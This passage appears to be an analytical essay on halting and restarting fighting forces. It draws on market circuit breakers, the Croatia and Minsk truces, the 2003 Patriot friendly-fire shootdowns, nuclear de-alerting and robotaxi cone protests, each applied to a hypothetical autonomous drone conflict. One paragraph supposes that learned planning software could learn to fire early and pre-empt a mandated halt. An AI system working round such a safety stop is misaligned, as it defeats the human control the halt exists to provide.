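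China's experience suggests that a long halt is dangerous when its trigger is just above the trigger for a short one. Suppose Blue and Red stop for fifteen minutes when fire reaches 500 weapons a minute, and for a whole day when it reaches 550. When the first halt ends, both commanders know that a slight increase in fire will stop the fighting for a day, and each has had fifteen minutes to prepare a salvo. It would be safer to set the triggers far apart, or to make the second halt as short as the first. Hiding the trigger or ending the halt at a random time might also weaken the rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts a smaller magnet effect when the trigger is volatility rather than price.

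A breaker can also push activity elsewhere. Subrahmanyam considered a halt that closes a main market and a smaller one together, and found that traders move to the smaller market before the halt. Prices then swing less in the main market and more in the smaller one. Similarly, if Blue and Red count only the weapons fired in the strait, commanders who want to avoid a halt could shift the fighting to the ports on either side, which would lower the count even though the war had spread.

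It is also hard to know which early actions a breaker should stop. *Circuit breakers and market runs* describes some traders who sell because they fear a shortage of buyers later, and others who sell because they need the money now. Stopping the first group can do good and stopping the second does harm, but the authorities may be unable to tell them apart. The breaker in the strait would have the same problem, because its count would rise equally whether drones fired to get ahead of a feared halt or to fight off a real attack.

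Automation could make a rush more uniform. If every ship in Red's fleet uses the same planning software, and that software treats a possible halt as a reason not to wait, all the ships will fire early at the same value of *p*. Human captains would probably disagree about how close the halt was, and some would wait. Designers could forbid the software to take the halt into account, but a program that learns from simulated battles with a breaker might learn to fire early anyway. The simulations should still include the breaker, because a trigger chosen from exercises without a breaker may trip more often than its designers expect.

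## Truces used to rearm: Croatia 1992–1995 and the Minsk agreements

A truce can last for years, long enough for a side to rebuild its army. Croatia used a truce this way between 1992 and 1995, then retook most of the land it had lost. Ukraine and Russia both grew stronger under the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, and each accuses the other of exploiting them.

### Croatia, 1992–1995

Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991. By the end of the year, Serb rebels backed by the Yugoslav army held more than a quarter of the country and had named it the Republic of Serbian Krajina. Croatia's defence minister and a Yugoslav general signed a ceasefire in Sarajevo on 2 January 1992. Under UN envoy Cyrus Vance's plan, the Yugoslav army would leave, the local Serb forces would disarm, and UN peacekeepers would move into most of the rebel-held land, which became the UN Protected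 Areas.

When the Yugoslav army left, it handed many of its weapons to the Krajina Serbs. The Serbs put some of the heavy weapons into depots with two locks. The UN held the key to one lock and the Serbs held the key to the other. In January 1993 Croatian troops attacked near Maslenica to reopen the route to the southern coast, and the Serbs broke into the depots and took their weapons back.

Croatia had raised about 200,000 soldiers by the end of 1991, many of them barely trained and carrying weapons seized from Yugoslav barracks. During the truce it sent large numbers home and built a core of professional brigades. The UN had banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia in September 1991, but Croatia spent about $1 billion on arms from around the world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Croatia Built Up Military Might*. At a parade in Zagreb in May 1995 it displayed Russian anti-aircraft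 missiles, East German fighter planes and Ukrainian tanks. The defence writer Tim Ripley told the newspaper that only NATO ships in the Adriatic were enforcing the embargo.

Croatia also hired MPRI, an American company staffed by retired officers, to train its army. MPRI said it taught leadership and how an army should work under civilian control, not how to plan an offensive. How much it contributed to the later victories is still disputed. Croatian troops had also gained experience in several limited attacks during the truce. *The Medak Pocket* (Međimorec, 2002), a Croatian account of one of these attacks, presents such victories as signs of the army's growing ability.

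In February 1995 there were still 15,000 peacekeepers in Croatia. The Christian Science Monitor's *Croatia's Countdown to War* quoted General Anton Tus, President Franjo Tudjman's chief military adviser, as saying Croatia would not try to regain all the occupied territory by force. On 1 May about 7,200 Croatian troops attacked Western Slavonia, one of the protected areas, and took it within days. On 4 August Croatia sent about 130,000 soldiers against the main part of Krajina, where perhaps 27,000 to 34,000 defended a front of about 630 kilometres. By the evening of 7 August the Croatian army had won and retaken almost a fifth of the country's territory, and between 150,000 and 200,000 Serbs had fled. Croatian forces killed hundreds of Serb civilians during and after the offensive.

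Both sides' complaints have some basis. Croatia defended its conduct by arguing that the truce had failed on its own terms, since the Serbs had not disarmed and the Croats they had expelled could not go home. The Krajina Serbs saw Croatia's conduct as proof that it had used the peacekeepers as cover while it prepared to drive the Serbs out.

The truce favoured Croatia mainly because Croatia had more resources for rearming. It had roughly ten times as many people as Krajina, and ports and an economy that could pay for weapons. Krajina depended on Serbia, which was under UN sanctions from 1992 and did not send its army to help in August 1995. Besides having time to rearm, Croatia gained a better position in the weeks before the August offensive by advancing through neighbouring Bosnia, which let its forces threaten Krajina's capital, Knin, from behind.

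### What the Minsk agreements required

Ukraine accepted the first Minsk agreement in September 2014, after Russian forces had helped to surround and nearly destroy its troops at Ilovaisk. *In the Shadow of the Minsk Agreements* (Soldatenko, 2025) argues that Kyiv wanted to stop its defences from collapsing, and that Moscow wanted to take advantage of its gains while avoiding further sanctions and keeping the United States from arming Ukraine. Russia and the separatists regrouped over the next few months and attacked again in January 2015. Ukraine accepted harsher terms in February, while its troops were under pressure at Debaltseve.

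The February agreement, Minsk-2, was only about 1,000 words long. It called for a ceasefire, followed by the withdrawal of heavy weapons and foreign troops. Ukraine would regain control of its border with Russia only after giving the separatist regions more autonomy and letting them hold local elections. Soldatenko points out that this order left Russia free to keep supplying the separatists. The text also set no limit on how many soldiers or weapons Ukraine and Russia could have away from the front.

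*Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a RAND study by Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), traces much of Minsk-2's failure to vague drafting. The agreement gave no coordinates for the lines from which both sides had to withdraw their guns. It did not name Russia as a party to the conflict, so Russia had no explicit duties. It required Ukraine to reform its constitution by the end of 2015 but left unclear whether this still applied if the ceasefire never took hold. It also had no procedure for revising terms that weren't working. Political leaders, rather than technical experts, had negotiated it while the battle went on.

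The rules of an automatic pause would also have to cover partial compliance. Blue and Red might agree to halt and then pull back their launchers. If Red halts but leaves its launchers in place, Blue's machines would need a rule for whether to stay halted.

Minsk-2 greatly reduced the fighting, though shooting continued almost every day. By early 2022 the war had killed more than 14,000 people, many of them before Minsk-2.

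### What the monitors could and could not see

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had sent civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014. The mission began with 100 monitors and had 689 by February 2022, for a front of more than 400 kilometres. They counted explosions and shots and reported them quickly. But as Charap and colleagues explain, the monitors had no authority to say who was responsible, and the OSCE, to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, worked by consensus, which in practice ruled out any change to their mandate. Minsk-2 also contained no penalty for violations.

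The monitors also could not see everything that mattered. In August 2018 one of their drones filmed trucks crossing the Russian border at night on a dirt track, where there was no official crossing. That October, after signal interference, they lost contact with a drone that was watching another convoy near the border. In a survey of 26 Ukrainian soldiers for Snake Island Institute's *Russia's Strategic Exploitation of Military Pauses in Ukraine*, respondents said the ceasefire held only while monitors were present. Because the sample was small and one-sided, the survey is better evidence of how Ukrainian soldiers saw the truce than of how often it held.

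Charap and colleagues recommend that any new ceasefire treat interference with the monitors' sensors as a violation. Blue and Red would need a similar rule in the strait, but it would be hard to apply. If Red jammed the radio band that both Blue's drones and the monitors use, it could say it was only defending itself against Blue.

Direct contact between the two armies worked better for a time. Russian and Ukrainian officers served together in a joint centre, which had reportedly helped to stop 70 percent of attacks as of October 2016, according to Soldatenko. Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017.

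### How both armies changed by 2022

Ukraine's defence minister said in 2014 that the country had only 6,000 combat-ready troops. By 2021 the army had 145,000 to 150,000 soldiers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2021), and they were much better trained, partly by the United States and other NATO countries. The figures aren't directly comparable because not all the soldiers of 2021 were ready for combat, but the improvement was large.

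Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*. They call it testimony rather than scholarship because it relies on secret Ukrainian data and two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. By their count, Ukraine doubled its artillery battalions by 2019 and had 1,176 guns when Russia invaded, against Russia's 2,433. Ukraine had about 900 tanks, while Russia's invasion force had 2,800 and the separatists about 400.

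Low pay drove many Ukrainian soldiers out of the army during the truce. The army had to keep paying to train new specialists, but the departures also left the country with a large pool of experienced reservists. Russia's planners misjudged how many of them Ukraine could call up. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Ukraine could mobilise these veterans quickly in 2022 without lengthy training.

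Ukraine's weakest point was ammunition. Between 2014 and 2018, explosions at its depots destroyed more than 210,000 tonnes of it, three times what its army fired in five years of war in the east. Zabrodskyi and colleagues blame Russian sabotage. When Russia invaded, Ukraine had enough for just over six weeks of intense fighting, and by June 2022 Russia was firing ten times as much artillery as Ukraine. If a truce stops only the shooting, each side can still use sabotage to undo the other's rebuilding. The equivalent against drones might be to corrupt their software while they are halted.

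Russia also used the years after the Minsk agreements to prepare its forces. The Snake Island Institute, a partisan source, says Russia rotated troops through the east to give them combat experience and built railheads, depots and bases near the border. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that Russia's build-up in spring 2021 left equipment in place for the invasion the following year.

### Who wanted the time

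In December 2022 Angela Merkel, who had helped broker Minsk-2 as Germany's chancellor, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that the agreements had been "an attempt to give Ukraine time" and that Ukraine had used the time to get stronger, UnHerd reports. President Vladimir Putin replied that it was now clear nobody had meant to carry out the agreements, and that the invasion could have begun earlier, according to the Russian state agency TASS in *Special operation should have started earlier, but Russia still hoped for Minsk-2*.

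François Hollande, France's president in 2015, agreed with Merkel that Ukraine had gained time and strengthened its army. TASS reported this as confirmation that the agreements' sole purpose had been to gain time, which goes further than his quoted words. Merkel and Hollande were speaking after the invasion, when they had reason to present a failed agreement as a useful delay. Their remarks are weak evidence of what Kyiv intended in 2015, when its army was losing and it needed the fighting to stop.

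Charap and colleagues cite Russian experts who believe that Kyiv never intended to carry out the political reforms and used the ceasefire to prepare to retake the east. They also cite Western analysts who believe that Russia kept the conflict simmering to stop Ukraine from becoming a stable democracy aligned with the West. Both accounts could be partly right, since Ukraine put off reforms it had accepted under duress and Russia kept arming the separatists.

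It is less likely that Russia invaded because it thought Ukraine's army had grown too strong. Zabrodskyi and colleagues say that Russia planned to invade over ten days and that its military leadership was confident of winning. Moscow may still have feared that Ukraine would be harder to defeat later, or would move out of its reach politically. Soldatenko thinks Russia's main aim all along was to control Ukraine's political choices.

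The dispute has made a new pause harder to arrange. DW reported that Putin rejected a temporary truce in December 2024 because it would let Kyiv replenish its weapons. Ukraine fears that Russia would use a truce the same way.

### When the side falling behind prefers to fight

A pause shifts the balance toward the side that can rebuild faster because it has more industry, a richer ally or more recruits. The other side then has a reason to resume the war before the gap grows. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the side that is gaining cannot prove that it won't use its added strength later.

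In an invented example, Blue and Red stop fighting with 200 working drones each. Blue also has 300 damaged drones, which it repairs over four weeks at 75 a week. It builds 10 new drones a week throughout the pause. Red gets 40 more drones a week from its factories and an ally.

| Week of the truce | Blue's drones | Red's drones | Blue's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 4 | 540 | 360 | 60% |
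| 10 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 22 | 720 | 1,080 | 40% |

Assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the drones. Winning the whole strait is worth 100, keeping half of it in peace is worth 50, and a war costs each side 20. If Blue fights in week 4, it can expect 60 − 20 = 40. If it waits and Red attacks in week 22, it can expect only 20. Let *q* be the probability of that attack. Waiting is then worth

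20*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 30*q*,

so Blue prefers to fight in week 4 if *q* is above one third. By week 10 fighting is worth only 30, and *q* would have to exceed two thirds. If Blue thinks an attack as likely as not, it prefers fighting to waiting from early in the second week until the middle of the seventh, and week 4 is its best date.

Red would gain nothing from the attack that Blue fears, because in week 22 it could expect 60 − 20 = 40 from a war, less than the 50 it has in peace. But Blue doesn't know how Red values the strait or what losses it would accept. Red has a similar worry in the first four weeks, while Blue is repairing its drones and pulling ahead.

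Limiting the number of drones would help. If the truce capped each fleet at 600 drones, both would reach the cap in week 10, and an attack in week 22 would leave Blue with 30 instead of 20. Blue would then prefer to fight in week 4 only if *q* were above one half. The cap works only if each side can count the other's drones, including those in warehouses.

Unlike Blue, the Krajina Serbs never launched a major offensive to stop Croatia's build-up, even though they were falling behind for three years. They already held most of the land they wanted, and may have counted on Serbia and the peacekeepers to deter an attack. A side can therefore lose from a pause without resuming the war early, if it underestimates the danger or is too weak to act on it.

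### Why parties agree to stop fighting

ETH Zurich's *Why conflict parties cease fighting* describes a dataset of 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil wars between 1989 and 2020. In nearly 70 percent of the ceasefires, the parties gave peaceful resolution of the conflict as a primary motive. A fifth were short humanitarian pauses, for instance to deliver aid or recover bodies. Others served to contain the violence without settling anything, and some gave the parties time to rearm or tighten their hold on territory.

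These figures don't measure how often rearming was the real motive. The 70 percent figure is based on what the parties said, and a side that wants time to buy tanks is unlikely to say so. One ceasefire can also serve several purposes. The researchers note that local truces in Syria relieved besieged civilians but may also have helped the government's wider military plans.

They also found that ceasefires are less likely while a government has outside support against rebels. A government with a steady supply of weapons can keep fighting, and may see less need for a pause than rebels who are running short.

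Some parties avoid the problem by negotiating while they fight. Clayton, Mason and colleagues note in *Ceasefires* (2025) that Colombia's government and the FARC rebels agreed to a bilateral ceasefire only after settling the main issues between them. In an earlier round of talks, from 1999 to 2002, the government had withdrawn its troops from an area about the size of Switzerland, and the FARC had used it to recruit and train. Negotiating without a truce denies the enemy that chance, but people continue to die in the fighting during the talks.

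Clayton and colleagues study only civil wars and caution that wars between states may differ, partly because both armies can withdraw to their own territory. Two navies in the strait could do the same, which would make them easier to separate but give each a safe place to rebuild.

### What a pause gives an autonomous force

No public study measures how much an autonomous force gains from a halt, so any estimate has to be inferred from what other forces have gained and from what drones can do.

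A pause of minutes is too short to build anything, but a crew can change a small drone's battery in a minute or two. If Blue's drones can fly for an hour and must circle for fifteen minutes, they use up a quarter of their flying time, while Red's reserve sits on deck fully charged. Red can also move drones closer and record which of Blue's radars are switched on. Blue would do better to land its halted drones, if it has somewhere safe to put them. A side that provoked ten fifteen-minute halts in a day would gain two and a half hours for repairs, though not all at once.

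During a pause of several days, both sides can repair damaged drones, bring in replacements and study recordings of the last fight. If Red's engineers learn why Blue's drones mistook a decoy for a ship, they can build more such decoys, and Blue's engineers can retrain the software to recognise them. Croatia had to train its army brigade by brigade, but a force that has tested a software fix can copy it to every drone within hours. Which side gains more from the pause therefore depends less on factories than it did in Croatia, and more on which side has better recordings and engineers.

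New hardware takes longer to introduce. In 2024, Russian units began using drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and by 2025 Ukrainian units were using many of their own. A fifteen-minute halt would be too short for such a change, but a truce of several months might be long enough. A pause could also slow the side that learns mainly from combat, because constant fighting makes both sides adapt quickly.

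Software improvements are much harder to monitor than tanks. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that after Ukraine's gunners adopted a mapping program called Kropyva, the time needed to set up artillery units fell by 80 percent. An inspector who counted guns before and after would have found no change. In the strait, a cap of 600 drones per side would not cover a software update that made each of Red's drones twice as effective.

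Blue and Red could agree to freeze their software during a long halt, and inspectors could check a digital fingerprint of the code on each drone. But the halt may have begun because of a fault in that code, and a freeze would stop engineers from fixing it. The agreement could allow repairs that both sides had reviewed, although Blue would then have to show Red part of how its drones work.

A halt with rules written for fifteen minutes may also last for weeks if neither government wants to restart its drones. It would be safer to agree beforehand on rules for what happens after, say, the first day, including how far forces may move and how many new drones each side may bring in.

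## Halting and restarting a defence: Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Restarting a halted force can be as dangerous as halting it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and commanders responded by putting Patriot launchers on standby. Ten days after the shootdown, a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching and an order went out to make the launchers ready. A Patriot then destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. People debating whether to take nuclear missiles off high alert also worry about restarts, though a nuclear force might need hours or days to return to readiness.

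### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer classifies whatever the radar tracks, partly by how the object flies and partly by whether it answers an identification signal. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything it classifies as a valid threat unless a person stops it.

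Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He learned from one of its engineers that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to direct each shot.

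The launchers have a separate setting, standby or ready. The two settings together determine what happens when a threat appears.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No launch | Launch if a person approves it |
| **Automatic mode** | No launch | Launch unless a person stops it |

### The loss of the Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars. The descending jet met the computer's criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the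 world.

The battery sent the identification signal and got no answer. According to the inquiry, the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit.

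The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the launch. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short pause might therefore have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waited like this under a real attack could have died.

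US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the command's finding that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and not been negligent. The British inquiry found a wider range of causes. Five of its eight contributory factors concerned the Patriot, including the rules that let a battery fire in self-defence and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

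### The order to make launchers ready

The Patriots continued to misidentify aircraft. Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, who saw operators wondering whether the ballistic missiles on their screens were real.

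By Hawley's account, commanders told units to put their launchers on standby after the Tornado incident but left the control stations in automatic mode. They apparently wanted to check each target again before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode.

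Hawley believes the apparent ballistic missile was a false track caused by interference between radars. As the Patriot missile neared the place where its target should have been, it switched on its seeker and detected an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

If Hawley is right, standby had stopped the launchers without withdrawing the computer's permission to fire. In the strait, Blue's circuit breaker could likewise stop its drones in the middle of an attack without withdrawing their permission to fire. If an officer later switched them on just to have them ready, they might carry on with the attack. To prevent this, Blue's software would need separate commands for making the drones ready and for letting them fire.

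Patriot crews were poorly placed to notice the trap. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a US Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), found that they generally knew little about how the data loaded into the system at start-up affected the air battle. Patriot sites in different countries also did not share information about anomalies.

### Conflicting accounts of the second shooting

Nobody disputes that a Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The account of the standby order and the fatal restart comes mainly from Hawley, who investigated the incidents for the Army in 2004, read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system. Scharre gives much the same account but relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so he doesn't confirm it independently. He also says Army investigators never established why the missile hit the jet, and he treats the seeker explanation as a possibility.

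The official version is different. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The findings mention neither standby nor a false track. Hawley also wrote in an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), that the system had misclassified the aircraft.

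The two accounts may describe the same order. Hawley says that telling the batteries to make their launchers ready amounted to telling them to fire, and Central Command may have recorded it as an order to fire. But if the centre deliberately ordered a launch, the main failure was misidentification, and the standby arrangement mattered much less. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it did. Even the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense and had access to classified briefings, said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

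The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley thought unfair. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts may be true, since a higher command can reject a board's advice.

### What the inquiries recommended

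The British inquiry made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary mostly concern things Britain controlled, such as research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail and closer coordination between those who planned flights and those who ran them. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure. Britain could not rewrite the Patriot's software or rules, so the inquiry asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

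The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board called for repairs to the identification system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, more operator control, and training exercises that included surprises.

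More human control does not guarantee a correct decision. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, and two decades later the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea, hitting one. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) describes an investigation that found the ship's captain had a poor grasp of the situation. Scharre nevertheless credits human operators with limiting the damage in 2003, because they could stop a malfunctioning Patriot. A fully autonomous version might have repeated the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles.

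### The cost of staying halted

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each launch. Hawley argues that this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the Patriots to engage.

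The restriction could have been disastrous two weeks earlier. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. It found that the Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. People in those areas would have had good reason to object to a halt, even though pilots flying overhead had good reason to want one.

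Patriot alarms were hard to interpret because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. If a Patriot mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile and recognised every real missile, 41,000 sorties and nine real missiles would produce about four false alarms, and 69 percent of all alarms would be genuine. If it mistook one sortie in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, and only 18 percent of all alarms would be genuine. Once the enemy has stopped firing, every alarm is false, but the crew cannot know that the enemy has stopped for good.

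An opponent could exploit this uncertainty by provoking a restart instead of a halt. Suppose Blue's defences are on standby and its aircraft are flying home over the strait. Red creates a false missile track, Blue hurriedly restarts its defences, and its missiles hit its own aircraft. If the halt were mutual, Blue would also appear to have fired first.

Leaving self-defence on throughout a halt avoids a hurried restart, but a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in self-defence. Such a halt is therefore only as safe as the defences' identification of what is approaching. Clearing friendly aircraft from the area or sending them home along agreed corridors, as the Defense Science Board suggested, helps because it gives the defences fewer chances to make a mistake.

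### The dispute over nuclear alert

The United States and Russia each keep hundreds of nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. De-alerting means making them slower to launch, for example by storing their warheads separately or setting a safety switch that a crew can undo only at the silo. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 missiles off alert, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev soon took about 500 missiles off alert in return. That was an easy case, because the American missiles were already due for retirement and the Cold War was ending.

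Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued for going much further in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). They feared that leaders with only minutes to decide might launch because of a false warning. In January 1995 Russian radar operators had detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm had reached President Boris Yeltsin.

Critics replied that de-alerting could make a crisis more dangerous. Kathleen Bailey and Franklin Barish (1999), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, and the former American arms control official Christopher Ford (2008), in *Dilemmas of Nuclear Force De-Alerting*, warned of a race to return to alert. If both sides start at the same time, and Blue's missiles need 24 hours to become ready while Red's need 18, Red has six hours in which only its missiles can fire. Blue therefore wants to start early, but Red may interpret an early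 start as preparation for an attack. The American government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review made a similar argument, that an enemy might attack before the missiles were back on alert.

The economist Thomas Schelling had identified the underlying problem in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). He argued that countries that gave up their weapons could still race to rebuild them, so the danger depended on how much advantage a small lead would give.

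Supporters of de-alerting try to make that lead worthless. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel proposed keeping several hundred warheads on submarines at sea, where an enemy could not find them, so a strike would not save Red from retaliation even if its land-based missiles were ready six hours early. Supporters also propose de-alerting in stages. In 2015 a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, led by the retired American general James Cartwright, suggested that the United States and Russia take a fifth of their alert forces off alert within a year and the rest within ten. Launching would eventually take one to three days of preparation.

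Their remaining answer is verification. Inspectors can check that warheads are in storage, and moving them back to hundreds of silos takes trucks, crews and time, so a country that cheated would find it hard to get far ahead unnoticed. Inspection works less well for submarines, because it might give away where they are. The critics are right that a race could happen, but their case is much weaker for a country whose submarines could survive the other side's first strike.

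### Forces that restart in seconds

Drones could return to action so fast that a difference in restart times would hardly matter. If Red's drones restart in one second and Blue's in five, a Red drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour gains only about 170 metres. Red gains far more if it restarts secretly and Blue takes time to notice and respond. The distance that Red's weapons cover before Blue is active again is

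distance = speed × (time to notice + time to decide + time to restart).

Suppose Blue needs 20 seconds to notice, 90 to decide and 5 to restart. In those 115 seconds Red's drones cover 4.8 kilometres, so Blue is safe from them if the halt keeps the two fleets 10 kilometres apart. A missile flying at 600 metres a second covers 69 kilometres, about twice the width of the strait, so Blue would be too late even if it halved its decision time. The race to return to alert is therefore a serious worry with fast missiles at short range, and much less of a worry with slow drones that start far apart.

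If Blue saves time by letting its software decide when to restart, and Red does the same, one false track could bring both fleets back into action within seconds, and the halt would have given people no time to think.

The supporters' answer that applies best to drones is keeping a survivable force. If Blue keeps some armed ships out of Red's reach, its officers can risk halting the drones for a few minutes to check a doubtful track, because losing them would not leave Blue helpless, though Blue may still lose whatever they were protecting.

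Staged steps are harder to copy because returning a warhead to a missile takes hours and leaves visible signs, whereas software can go through ten stages of readiness in a fraction of a second. Designers could restore some of the delay physically, such as by landing the drones and having crews remove a part that the weapons need to fire. Red's inspectors could then see that Blue's drones could not fire, and Blue would have to send people out to put the parts back before it could attack. Blue could not use those drones to defend itself at short notice either, so it makes sense to disable only attack weapons, as far as Blue and Red can agree on which those are.

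## Forcing a machine to stop by setting off its safety rules

Anyone who knows what makes a machine stop may be able to stop it on purpose. Protesters did this to driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, and Russia and Ukraine do it to each other's drones by jamming their radio links. Hackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant set off a shutdown in 2017, apparently by mistake. Drone sightings closed Copenhagen Airport in 2025, and the police never established whether any drones had been there. Owners who suffer halts like these may remove the safety rule that causes them.

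### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, members of a group called Safe Street Rebel cycled around San Francisco at night putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars. According to Mission Local (2023), whose reporter followed the group for an evening, the cars' software treated a cone as a sign of an emergency, so the cars stopped. Waymo said its cars did not work that way, but KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that neither company answered questions about why a cone could disable the cars.

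Stopping for a cone is usually sensible, because cones mark roadworks and accidents. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who studied open-source data rather than Waymo's or Cruise's software, told the reporters that developers make driving software very cautious because a safety violation would be serious. But a car this cautious may also stop when it could safely go on.

A car with a cone on it stayed put until someone removed the cone or, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, until a technician reset the car. Company crews could arrive within ten minutes. On its best night that week, the group stopped about ten cars. Cruise ran about 300 cars at night and Waymo about 100, so if each stop lasted ten minutes, the two fleets together lost 100 minutes of driving, an average of 15 seconds per car.

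The protesters wanted both the halt and the publicity. One of the group's posts drew 4.6 million views in the days before a state commission was due to decide whether the companies could expand. The protesters paid nothing for the cones, which had been abandoned, but risked prosecution. The commission later approved the expansion by three votes to one.

The protest also affected other people. The city's transport agency complained that disabled driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews and buses. The protesters tried to leave cars with passengers alone, but they could not always see through the dark windows, and one woman swore at them from inside a Waymo.

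### Airports and drone sightings

Airports suspend flights when unidentified objects appear nearby, because a collision could bring down an aircraft. On 22 September 2025 Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours after reports of two or three large drones. The airport said the closure diverted 31 flights, delayed or cancelled about 100, and affected about 20,000 passengers (TimesLIVE, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say*, 2025). Officials decided not to shoot at the drones because passengers, aircraft and fuel depots were below, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

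Paternoster and Schumann (2025), in *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'*, describe a series of closures that autumn, including ten disruptions in Belgium in eight days.

| Airport | Date in 2025 | Length of closure | What the police found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 22 September | 4 hours | Could neither confirm nor rule out drones |
| Oslo | 22–23 September | 3 hours | Could neither confirm nor rule out drones |
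| Munich | Early October | Several closures, one overnight | No immediate suspect |
| Berlin | Early November | Nearly 2 hours | Could not immediately find the drone |

Many officials suspected Russia. A Danish police inspector thought a "capable actor" was showing off and perhaps practising. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she could not rule out Russian involvement. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suspected Russia of most of the flights over his country. Michel Liégeois, a professor of international relations in Belgium, argued that so many sightings of sophisticated drones in such a short time could not be random. Russia denied any involvement.

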